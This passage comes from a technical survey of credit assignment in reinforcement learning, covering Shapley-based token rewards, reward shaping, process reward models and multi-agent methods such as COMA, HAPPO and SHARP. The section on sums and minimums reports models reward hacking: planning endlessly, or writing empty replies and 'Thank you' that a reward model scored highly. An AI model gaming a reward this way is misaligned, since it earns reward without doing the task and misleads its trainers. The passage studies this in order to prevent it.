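The credits telescope, so over the episode they sum to G − V(0), the final return G minus the policy's expected return at the start. In the terms used for other systems, each step is a part, and an absent step is one that the policy has not yet chosen. Only one ordering counts, so an episode of n steps needs n + 1 values.

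Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it picks up a key and then opens a door with it. It picks up the key half the time.

| Chance of opening the door with the key | V(0) | V(1), has key | V(2), door open | Credit to key | Credit to door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The key and the door form an AND system, because the agent needs both to get the reward. Unlike the photographs that had to come before their labels, the key earns credit before the agent opens the door, because the policy may still do so. As the agent gets better at opening doors, more of the credit goes to the key and less to the door.

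A change in expected return can also include luck. If an agent sends a sensible request and the server fails, the expected return falls through no fault of the agent. We can separate the action's effect from luck by also computing the expected return after the action but before the response, which is the action's *Q-value*. The Q-value minus the expected return before the action is the *advantage*, and the rest of the change is luck.

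*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) turns chronological credit into a training method for delayed rewards. The method trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the difference between two consecutive predictions, and a correction at the end makes the total match the actual return. In the Atari game Bowling, where the score arrives at the end of the episode, the method moves the reward to the actions that steer the ball into the pins.

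A predictor could simply read the score from the last state, and early actions would then receive no credit. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed it the differences between consecutive states.

RUDDER proves that redistributing reward across the steps of an episode leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided every episode keeps the same total. In the ideal redistribution, the expected reward for a step is the difference between consecutive Q-values, and the expected future reward is always zero. The average immediate reward for an action then equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so an agent can rank its actions by average immediate reward alone.

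On three small tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was much faster than the standard methods, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The gains were more modest on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 and had higher final scores on 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

They also tried computing the contributions with integrated gradients, but prefer differences of predictions. Integrated gradients uses information from later in the episode to credit a step, so the step's reward may depend on what happens after it.

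Later methods fit a separate reward for each step instead. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that chooses the step rewards whose sum best predicts the return and one that spreads the return evenly over the steps. If each fitted reward depends only on its own state and action, later steps cannot change it. But when steps interact, these rewards may not add up to the true return, in which case the agent optimises a different total.

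### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also add rewards to guide an agent without redistributing the original one. *Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra rewards telescope to Φ(end) − Φ(start), whatever route the agent takes.

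In a maze, the potential could be minus the distance to the exit. An agent that starts ten squares away collects 10 in total by any route out, because each step away from the exit subtracts as much reward as a step towards it adds. If the designer rewarded steps towards the exit but did not penalize steps away from it, the agent could collect unlimited reward by pacing back and forth.

From a state s in the middle of an episode, the remaining extra rewards likewise add up to Φ(end) − Φ(s). If every ending has potential zero, this sum is −Φ(s), which is the same for all the actions available in s. The extra rewards therefore don't change how those actions rank by *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from a step to the end of the episode.

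If the only original reward comes at the end and the potential is the exact expected return, the shaped rewards are the chronological credits. In practice nobody knows the exact expected return in advance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the delayed reward in place, so learning can still be slow. In their experiments, RUDDER learned much faster than shaping with any of the three potentials they tried.

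### Shapley rewards for text

The same problem arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on human preferences gives a single score to a complete response, which may contain hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to split this score among tokens, grammatical phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response.

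To compute v(S), they keep the units in S, fill the other positions with blanks and score the result with the reward model. They define v(none) as 0. If the reward model gives blank text a nonzero score, the Shapley value spreads that score equally over the units, so a unit may receive credit unrelated to its content.

To reduce the number of runs, they use *Owen values*, which average over a smaller set of orderings. The units form nested groups, such as the words of a phrase, and the members of a group stay adjacent in every ordering. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of units. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, later restated the method, but the formula given there for the Owen value assigns every member its whole group's share, so taken literally it would count the credit of a three-word phrase three times.

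The reward at step t combines the Shapley credit with the original score:

The reward at step t, R(t), is the KL penalty plus α times the Shapley credit of the unit that ends at t. At the last step, R(t) also includes (1 − α) times the final score.

The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. With α = 0, the model receives the whole score at the end, and with α = 1, the Shapley credits replace that end score.

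In one film review, "powerful" receives +2.2 and "moving" +4.0, while several words in "initially disturbing to sit through" receive negative credit. Cao and colleagues compared the method with the usual approach of giving a single reward at the end, and with splitting the reward evenly over the tokens. The table gives the reward model's average scores on new prompts.

| Task | Model | Reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
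|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The reward model supplied both the training signal and these scores, so a separate judge is a useful check. Language-model judges preferred the outputs of models trained with SCAR to those of models trained with the single final reward in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions. Splitting the reward by phrase instead of by token reduced the time for 1,000 training steps on the summary task from 48 GPU-hours to 7, with similar results.

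### What the invariance theorem covers

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR does not change which policies are optimal. The Shapley credits sum to the final score, so the added rewards cancel over a complete episode and every policy has the same expected total reward before and after the change. They appeal to potential-based shaping, but their proof does not construct a potential.

The proof assumes complete credits and no discounting. It also covers only totals over whole episodes, whereas many learning algorithms evaluate an action by its reward-to-go. A small example shows that the difference matters.

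A summary has two sentences. Let a₁ = 1 if the first sentence states the main point and a₂ = 1 if the second does. The summary earns 1 if the point appears at least once, and stating it in the second sentence costs 0.3:

R = max(a₁, a₂) − 0.3a₂.

Suppose the first sentence has stated the point, so a₁ = 1. Leaving the point out of the second sentence gives a total of 1, and repeating it gives 0.7, so the model should leave it out.

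To find the Shapley credits when both sentences state the point, let a blank sentence count as 0. Then v(none) = 0, v(first) = 1, v(second) = 0.7 and v(both) = 0.7. The second sentence contributes 0.7 when it is added first and 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 when it is added last, so its credit is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The first sentence gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the second sentence omits the point, it has the same effect as a blank, so it gets 0 and the first sentence gets 1.

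| After a₁ = 1 | Omit the point (a₂ = 0) | Repeat the point (a₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shapley credit to the first sentence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley credit to the second sentence | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chronological credit to the second sentence | 0 | −0.3 |
| Reward-to-go at the second sentence, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Reward-to-go at the second sentence, α = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward-to-go at the second sentence, α = 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

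Without the KL penalty, the reward-to-go is 1 − α for omitting the point and 0.2α + 0.7(1 − α) = 0.7 − 0.5α for repeating it. Repeating it has the higher value when 0.7 − 0.5α > 1 − α, or α > 0.6. A learner that chooses by these values then gets a total reward of 0.7 instead of 1.

The Shapley credits still sum to the total in both columns. But repeating the point lowers the first sentence's credit by 0.5, and the second sentence's reward-to-go misses that loss because it excludes earlier steps. No potential could produce these rewards, since the first sentence's credit depends on what the model writes next. Under chronological credit, later choices cannot change an earlier step's credit, so comparisons of reward-to-go stay correct.

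Cao and colleagues train with PPO, a standard algorithm that updates the model using the rewards from each action onwards. They set α to 0.8 for two tasks and 1.0 for the third. The threshold of 0.6 applies only to this example, so these settings do not show that their models learned the wrong behaviour. The models' scores improved, which suggests that the less noisy signal helped more than any such bias hurt on those tasks.

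The theorem is correct for a learner that credits every action with the total reward for the whole episode. But such a learner would gain nothing from the split, because the Shapley rewards always add up to the original score. The method helps because the learner ignores earlier rewards, and the theorem does not cover learners that do this.

A second reply is that blanks are only an approximation. Cao and colleagues write that v(S) would ideally be the expected score when the policy rewrites the missing units. Let p be the probability that the policy states the point in the first sentence, independently of the second. When the second sentence comes first in the ordering, repeating the point is worth 0.7 and omitting it is worth p. When the second sentence comes last, repeating the point lowers the score by 0.3. On average, repetition gets (0.7 − p − 0.3)/2 = (0.4 − p)/2 more credit than omission.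 Training therefore favors repetition, the worse action, when p is below 0.4 with α = 1, and when p is below 0.25 with α = 0.8. Rewriting the missing text helps only once the policy usually states the point in the first sentence.

### Candidates without an order

Averaging over orders seems more natural when a model offers several suggestions and the user picks the best. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, where a list's reward is that of its best item. It modifies GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. Under GRPO, a poor suggestion therefore gets the same credit as a good one in the same list.

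Ai and colleagues instead give each suggestion its Shapley value multiplied by the number of suggestions. If a user rates three suggestions 5, 4 and 3, GRPO gives each of them 5, while their method gives them 7.5, 4.5 and 3. The tokens of the model's reasoning keep the full reward. They avoid crediting single tokens because each token's contribution depends on the order of the tokens in the text. Their method did better than GRPO on summaries, code suggestions and film recommendations.

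A suggestion with no value can no longer get credit from its neighbours, but a redundant one still can. Suppose the first of two suggestions suits 60% of users. A second one that suits the same users adds nothing, while one that suits a different 20% raises the chance of a match from 60% to 80%. When both suggestions suit a user, each gets a credit of 1, and when only one does, it gets 2. The redundant suggestion therefore averages 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the useful one only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. GRPO would give them averages of 0.6 and 0.8, which ranks them correctly, though with more noise.

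The user does not care about the order of the list, but the model writes the second suggestion after the first. To teach the model to write a good second suggestion, one should measure what that suggestion adds to the first.

### Sums, minimums and reward hacking

Some methods score each step directly instead of splitting a final reward. A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning for correctness. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up these scores leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task.

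Suppose a response has two sensible planning steps and then a wrong calculation.

| Step | Score | Reward-to-go (sum) | Reward-to-go (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| More planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Summing the scores encourages the planning and discourages the attempt at a solution, so the model can learn to plan forever, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Summing also treats the steps as independent, although a chain of reasoning is closer to an AND system, where a single error can spoil the answer. Unlike the potential in shaping, the scores do not telescope, so each extra step with a positive score raises the total.

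Cheng and colleagues therefore value a response by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and later steps get 0. To implement this, they multiply each score r(i) by the weight

exp(−r(i)/T) / Σ exp(−r(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the steps and T is 0.1. Almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, and the rest of the training code stays the same.

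They trained the process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They also tried *verifiable rewards*, which depend only on whether the final answer is right, and a mixture in which a tenth of the problems had known answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with sums collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The model reached 49.3 with the minimum and 53.3 with the mixture.

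These scores are from the best saved checkpoints, and taking the minimum only delayed the reward hacking. With process rewards alone, the model began hacking the reward in another way around step 270, by writing empty responses or remarks such as "Thank you", which the reward model scored highly. Mixing the rewards avoided this and scored 5 points higher than verifiable rewards alone, although 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark, AMC23.

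The minimum has an ordering problem of its own when all the scores are positive. If the first step scores 0.5 and the second 0.9, the first is the worst, so the second gets a reward of 0. If the second scores 0.4 instead, it becomes the worst step and gets a reward of 0.4. Training on reward-to-go alone would therefore favor the lower score. The process reward model gives incorrect steps negative scores, so this mainly affects choices among steps it scores as correct. Shifting the scores so that none is above zero would remove the problem, because the new worst step would then receive a negative return.

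### Orderings in recent language-model methods

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published up to July 2026, and sorts them by technique and by the size of the unit. The table sorts some of them by ordering instead.

| What the method measures | Ordering | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of the whole response | None | GRPO |
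| The expected outcome at successive points, from sampled continuations | Chronological | VinePPO, SPO |
| The loss when one step is removed or replaced | Last-in | SPRO, C3 |
| Average contributions to sets of units | All orderings, or those that keep groups together | ShapE-GRPO, SCAR |
| The actual turn against alternatives, judged after the outcome | Depends on what happens to later turns | HCAPO, CCPO |

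C3, HCAPO and CCPO all date from March 2026 and deal with agents that take many turns, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent. C3 replaces one turn with a default and estimates how the outcome would have changed. If the later turns stay as they were, this is a last-in effect. However, C3 usually has a language model estimate how the episode would have continued instead of rerunning the task, so the later turns may change too, which brings the measure closer to chronological credit. Methods labelled "leave-one-out" can therefore compute different quantities.

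Zhang therefore asks researchers to report the replacement action and the policy that continues the episode, because changing either changes the credit. The survey suggests that SCAR's Shapley values could serve as a gold standard for testing simpler methods, but the example of the two sentences is a reason not to use them that way for sequential decisions.

Chronological credit also depends on being able to return to the same point in the episode. Feeding a text back into a model may not restore the model's exact internal state, and a web page or database may have changed since the first run. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure how much the results vary.

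It may be impossible to tell from logs alone even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a hidden condition is on half of the time, and an agent presses button 1 when it is on and button 0 when it is off. In one world, button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the condition is off. In another, button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the condition is on. Every episode succeeds in both worlds, so the logs are identical. But choosing button 1 over button 0 raises the average success rate by 1/2 in the first world and lowers it by 1/2 in the second. The only way to tell the worlds apart is to run an experiment in which the agent presses the other button.

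### Splitting a reward over its terms

A reward often has several terms with different meanings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game that rewards damage to enemies and penalises damage to allies. Researchers first separated such terms to speed up learning, and later to explain an agent's choices.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is a sum of terms, R = Σ R(c). For a fixed policy, the Q-values of the terms add up exactly:

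Q(s, a) = Σ Q(c; s, a).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms are correlated. The terms do not interact, so their order does not matter.

This holds only if all the terms share one policy. An earlier method, HRA, learned each term's Q-value on the assumption that the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that term. The sum is then usually too high, because different terms may need incompatible actions:

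Σ max Q(c; s, a) ≥ max Σ Q(c; s, a),

where each maximum is over the actions a.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the effect in a small grid world with gold and treasure. Once it was directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended, without collecting the treasure or any gold. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold term gave a higher value to staying and collecting gold later, while the treasure term was calculated as if the agent could still take the treasure afterwards. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every term using the action that is best for the total, and prove that the terms' Q-values then converge to the correct ones.

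One way to explain why an agent prefers one action to another is to subtract the two actions' Q-values term by term, then find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Researchers who applied this method to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, found that shaping terms for speed and distance governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where they had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most.

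Shaping that follows the potential formula, with zero potential at every ending, would not have had this effect. It adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, and that amount cancels when one action's Q-value is subtracted from another's. If the learned Q-values were accurate, the shaping terms in Lunar Lander influenced which actions the agent preferred.

One can also split an additive reward by term and by time step at once, because the two sums can be taken in either order. *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers users both splits to help them understand an agent. A language model reads the reward function's code, identifies its meaningful components and rewrites the code to return them separately. This works when the reward is a sum, but there is no unique way to split a product into components that add up to it.

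Suppose a reward is the quality of an answer multiplied by a safety check, which is 0 if the answer fails and 1 if it passes. If quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the check goes from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0 to 0.8.

| Order of change | Credit to quality | Credit to the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, then safety check | 0 | 0.8 |
| Safety check, then quality | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Clipping a sum has a similar effect. If two terms contribute 0.8 and 0.7 but the total cannot exceed 1, the term added second raises the total by only 0.2 if it is the smaller term, or 0.3 if it is the larger. Taking logarithms turns a product of positive terms into a sum, but the credits then divide up the logarithm of the reward instead of the reward itself, and the method fails when a term is zero.

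### Removing a term and retraining

Developers often test a reward term by removing it and retraining the agent. If the policy is fixed, removing a term lowers the total reward by exactly that term's value. After retraining, the total may change by a different amount, because the agent may behave differently.

Suppose an agent can choose among three behaviours. The first earns 1 on speed and 0 on safety, the second earns 0 on speed and 1 on safety, and the third earns 0.8 on each. Trained on the sum of both terms, the agent chooses the third and earns 1.6. If it is trained on only one term, it chooses the behaviour that earns 1 on that term, which also earns 1 on the full reward. If an untrained agent earns 0, the interaction between the terms is 1.6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. Removing a term and retraining lowers the full reward by 0.6, although that term contributes 0.8 to the original policy's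 return.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments include a similar comparison. The table gives average benchmark scores before training and after training with each kind of reward, using the minimum for process rewards.

| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 | −3.2 |
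| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 | −4.1 |

In all three models, each kind of reward adds less when the other is present. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process rewards add 9.8 points on their own but only 5.0 on top of verifiable rewards, so their Shapley value is 7.4. Part of this interaction may arise because verifiable rewards covered every problem when used alone but only a tenth of the problems in the mixture.

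Such a test needs a common measure, here benchmark scores, because returns measured with different reward terms are not comparable. It also needs many training runs. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight terms, which have 256 subsets, and each subset needs several runs because results vary with the random seed. Training once with the full reward and once without each term takes only nine runs per seed, but it measures the effect of adding each term last, so two shaping terms that can replace each other would both look unnecessary.

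## Dividing credit among agents while they learn

When several agents learn together, they usually all receive the same team reward. Splitting that reward across time steps does not show which agent earned it. Suppose one of ten warehouse robots drops a parcel during an hour in which the other nine do well. The team's reward rises, so training makes the robot more likely to drop parcels. Such errors average out over many episodes, but they slow learning. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that an agent's teammates are also trying out new actions, so the shared reward becomes a very noisy signal when there are many agents.

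### Credit for one joint action

Two agents each push a heavy door with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and the team earns a reward of 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. The parts here are the agents' actions, and a part is absent until the agent's policy draws it. The team's expected reward is 1/4 before either agent acts, 1/2 once one has pushed, and 1 once both have. The advantage of pushing together is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

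| Rule | Credit to agent 1 | Credit to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Each agent last (COMA) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4. The last row counts it twice, so its total is 1/4 too high.

Placing each agent last is the oldest of these approaches. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines *difference rewards*, which give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Foerster and colleagues describe a version that replaces the agent's action with a default. An action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the amount subtracted does not depend on what the agent did. But someone has to choose the default,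 and each agent gets 1 for opening the door if the default is to stand still and 0 if it is to push. Difference rewards also usually need a simulator and an extra run for every agent.

COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems. It trains a central *critic*, a network that estimates the Q-value of the team's joint action and is needed only during training. Agent i's credit is

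A(i) = Q(s, a) − Σ π(b) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to agent i, and π(b) is the probability that its policy chooses b. The default is thus the agent's own average behaviour. For the door, the formula gives 1 − (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1/2.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent i. With five agents and ten actions each, it has ten outputs instead of 100,000. In combat tasks in the strategy game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods that train policies with a critic.

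Several later methods average over all orderings instead. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) replaces the shared reward with a local reward for each agent based on the Shapley value. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a central critic to approximate each agent's average contribution to groups of teammates, and reports that COMA performs poorly on many tasks. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability of existing Shapley methods to the need to learn many group values, and proposes directly learning credits that satisfy the axioms.

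These methods are often defended as fair. *SHAQ* (2021) gives all agents equal credit when they all act optimally, whatever their roles, and calls this extremely fair. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) appeals to stability. In a convex game, no group of agents could earn more alone than the sum of its members' Shapley values. But redundant agents do not form a convex game. In a two-agent OR system, each agent could earn 1 alone but gets only 1/2.

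### One ordering per update

A method can also use one ordering per update and change it between updates. This relies on the *multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma*, which *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses to train agents one after another.

Put the n agents in any order. Let Q(s; a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return when the first m agents take these actions and the rest follow their policies. With m = 0, this is V(s), the expected return before anyone acts. The advantage of the agent in position m, given the actions of those before it, is

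A(m) = Q(s; a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s; a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

The lemma states that

A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n) = Q(s; a₁, …, aₙ) − V(s).

The lemma holds for every ordering of the agents because the sum always telescopes. It also requires no conditions on the team's reward, whereas earlier methods such as QMIX assume the joint Q-function splits into individual ones in a particular way.

Updating agents one at a time prevents a failure that Zhong, Kuba and colleagues illustrate with a small game in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.8, for an average reward of 0.6. An agent that assumes its partner will not change expects 1.4 from choosing 1 and 0.4 from choosing 0. If both agents update at once, both switch to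 1 and the team earns −1. If A updates first, it switches to 1. B then does better by choosing 0, and the team earns 2. If B updates first, their choices are swapped and the team still earns 2.

HAPPO, one of two algorithms that Kuba and colleagues derive from the lemma, works as follows:

1. Run the current policies and estimate the advantage of the team's joint actions.
2. Draw a random ordering of the agents.
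3. Update each agent's policy in that order, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it and limiting the size of the change.

In the idealised version of step 3, each agent maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty for changing its policy. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's return rises by at least the sum of these maximised values. Each value is at least zero, because an agent can get zero by leaving its policy alone, so the team's return can't fall. This argument works for any ordering and doesn't require an agent's advantage to be a fair share of the team's, so there is no need to average over orderings. HAPPO replaces the penalty with a simpler limit, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

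Kuba and colleagues prove that if every ordering has a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn at each update, the idealised policies approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the team's return by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium may still be a poor outcome. Suppose the team gets 1 when both agents choose A, 2 when both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Two agents who both choose A are at an equilibrium, because either one would lower the return by switching alone.

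### Evidence that the order matters

A guarantee that the return won't fall doesn't determine how fast it rises or where it stops. Kuba and colleagues compared random and fixed orderings for HATRPO, their other algorithm, in simulations where each agent controls part of a robot's body. The fixed order led to worse final performance, especially with six agents rather than two, but it still beat a method that updates all agents at once.

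Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Order Matters* that a random order could be improved on too. HAPPO guarantees improvement for the team but not for each agent's update, so one agent may undo part of what an earlier one achieved. Their algorithm, Agent-by-agent Policy Optimization, corrects each advantage estimate for the changes that earlier agents have made. To choose the order, it alternates between picking the remaining agent whose expected advantage is largest in absolute value and picking one at random. With the rest of the algorithm unchanged, this *semi-greedy* rule did best in every task where they compared orderings.

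Across nine StarCraft maps, the new algorithm won 96.9% of games and HAPPO won 81.9%. That gap overstates the effect of order because it also reflects the correction and tighter limits on policy changes. In addition, Wang and colleagues made all the agents share one set of parameters on these maps, whereas Kuba and colleagues designed HAPPO for agents with separate parameters. In simulated five-a-side football, where the agents had separate parameters, the new algorithm averaged 9.01 goals and HAPPO averaged 2.68.

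Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PMAT*, study how the order in which agents choose their actions can change the team's result. They give the example of a footballer in a good position to shoot. If this player decides first, a teammate who knows about the planned shot can pass the ball, but a teammate who has to decide first may try to dribble instead.

PMAT builds on MAT, a transformer that generates the agents' actions one by one. In PMAT, a scoring network rates how important each agent's observations are. During training, PMAT draws the order in which agents act at random, with higher-rated agents more likely to go early. The scoring network learns from the team's advantage under each order.

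| Task | PMAT | MAT | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, ten identical units against eleven (win rate) | 99.4% | 97.5% | 93.1% |
| StarCraft, mixed unit types (win rate) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Football, counterattack (average score) | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.533 |
| Football, pass and shoot (average score) | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.890 |

PMAT's gain over MAT was larger on the StarCraft map where the agents had different roles. MAT with a fully random order did worse than PMAT in every task shown and was less stable. Randomness helped HATRPO because it gave every agent a chance to update first, but when the order determines what each agent knows, choosing it at random discards useful information.

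### Teams of language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) introduced SHARP, in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers use tools such as web search to complete them. The same model plays every role, with different prompts. Each agent's reward combines the team's success, credit for its own contribution and a score for valid tool calls.

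The paper describes the contribution credit as based on the Shapley value and prints the full Shapley formula. The formula it then uses for worker m is

credit(m) = R(τ) − R(τ without m),

where τ is the completed run and R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To compute the second term, the method masks the worker's part of the run and keeps everything else. This is a last-in effect, with no averaging over groups. Zhang, whose survey describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, nevertheless warns that any claim of fairness needs an explicit distribution over them. The planner receives a constant λ times the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

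The difference is clearest when workers duplicate each other's work. In the table, two workers report to a planner that needs their reports to answer correctly, and the Shapley values divide credit between the workers only.

| Case | SHARP, each worker | SHARP, planner | Shapley value, each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both reports are needed | 1 | λ | 1/2 |

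When either report is enough, the planner also gets no credit for assigning the work, although all three agents still receive the reward for the team's success.

Redundant workers can earn credit over many runs if they sometimes fail. If two workers each independently find the answer 80% of the time, at least one succeeds in 96% of runs. A worker gets a credit of 1 when it succeeds and the other fails, which happens in 16% of runs. Its average credit of 0.16 equals the amount the success rate would fall without it. That average is the right number for deciding whether to drop one worker, but doubling it to 0.32 understates the effect of dropping both, which would lower the success rate by 0.96.

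Masking a worker in a finished run can also miss its contribution, because later messages may repeat what it found. If a worker finds a name and the planner repeats it in the next subtask, the name remains in the run after the method masks the worker. The answer may then stay correct, and the worker gets no credit for an essential discovery.

On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56 and MATPO averaged 30.81, both using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. MATPO, which gives all agents the same reward, was the strongest earlier multi-agent method in the comparison. The paper also tested the planner's and workers' credits separately on one benchmark, MuSiQue.

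| Contribution credit used | Accuracy on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Both | 50.76 |

Crediting only one role adds only 0.60 or 1.00 points, depending on the role. The interaction is 50.76 − 47.60 − 48.00 + 47.00 = 2.16 points, more than half of the total gain of 3.76.

SHARP also reduced the share of workers with negative credit, which the paper calls harmful, from 5.48% to 4.40%, and raised the share with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining workers, about 83%, had zero credit. The paper suggests that many of them may be redundant or neutral, but a worker can get zero credit either because its report was useless or because its correct report duplicated another.

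In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO), Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone in a fresh run. This is also a last-in effect, so a Thinker that adds nothing gets zero, but the comparison is cleaner because the Solver's solo run includes nothing the Thinker wrote. The Solver has no matching credit, because removing it would leave no answer to score.

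With the GRPO training algorithm, all four models scored higher on the MATH500 benchmark with CCPO than with a shared reward, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a smaller test where one problem counts for 2.5 points, CCPO scored 10 points higher with one model but 12.5 lower with another. CCPO also used extra runs, so the two methods did not use equal computation.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) introduces C3, a method that credits individual messages. A team of language models can return to an earlier decision by restarting from its transcript, which is difficult or impossible in a physical environment. C3 returns to a message, substitutes alternatives and lets the team continue from each one. This is chronological credit, because later agents can react. Suppose the two unreliable workers report in turn and both succeed. The first worker's success raises the team's chances from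 96% to 100%, for a credit of 0.04, and the second worker's adds nothing, whereas SHARP would give both workers zero.

### Learning signals and fair accounts

A learning signal has to indicate which of its own actions an agent should take more often. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting an amount from this signal leaves the expected policy update unchanged if the amount does not depend on the agent's own action. CCPO's fresh run meets this condition, but SHARP's masked run may not, because the remaining text can depend on what the masked worker wrote.

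The same reasoning applies to every ordering in the door example. If training adjusts the log-odds that agent 1 pushes, and the agent currently pushes with probability 1/2, the update is half the agent's credit if it pushed and minus half its credit if it did not. The table gives agent 1's credit for each outcome, then the mean and standard deviation of the update.

| Rule | Both push | Only agent 1 | Only agent 2 | Neither | Mean update | Standard deviation |
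|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.217 |
| Agent 1 last (COMA) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 3/8 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0.063 |
| Agent 1 first | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

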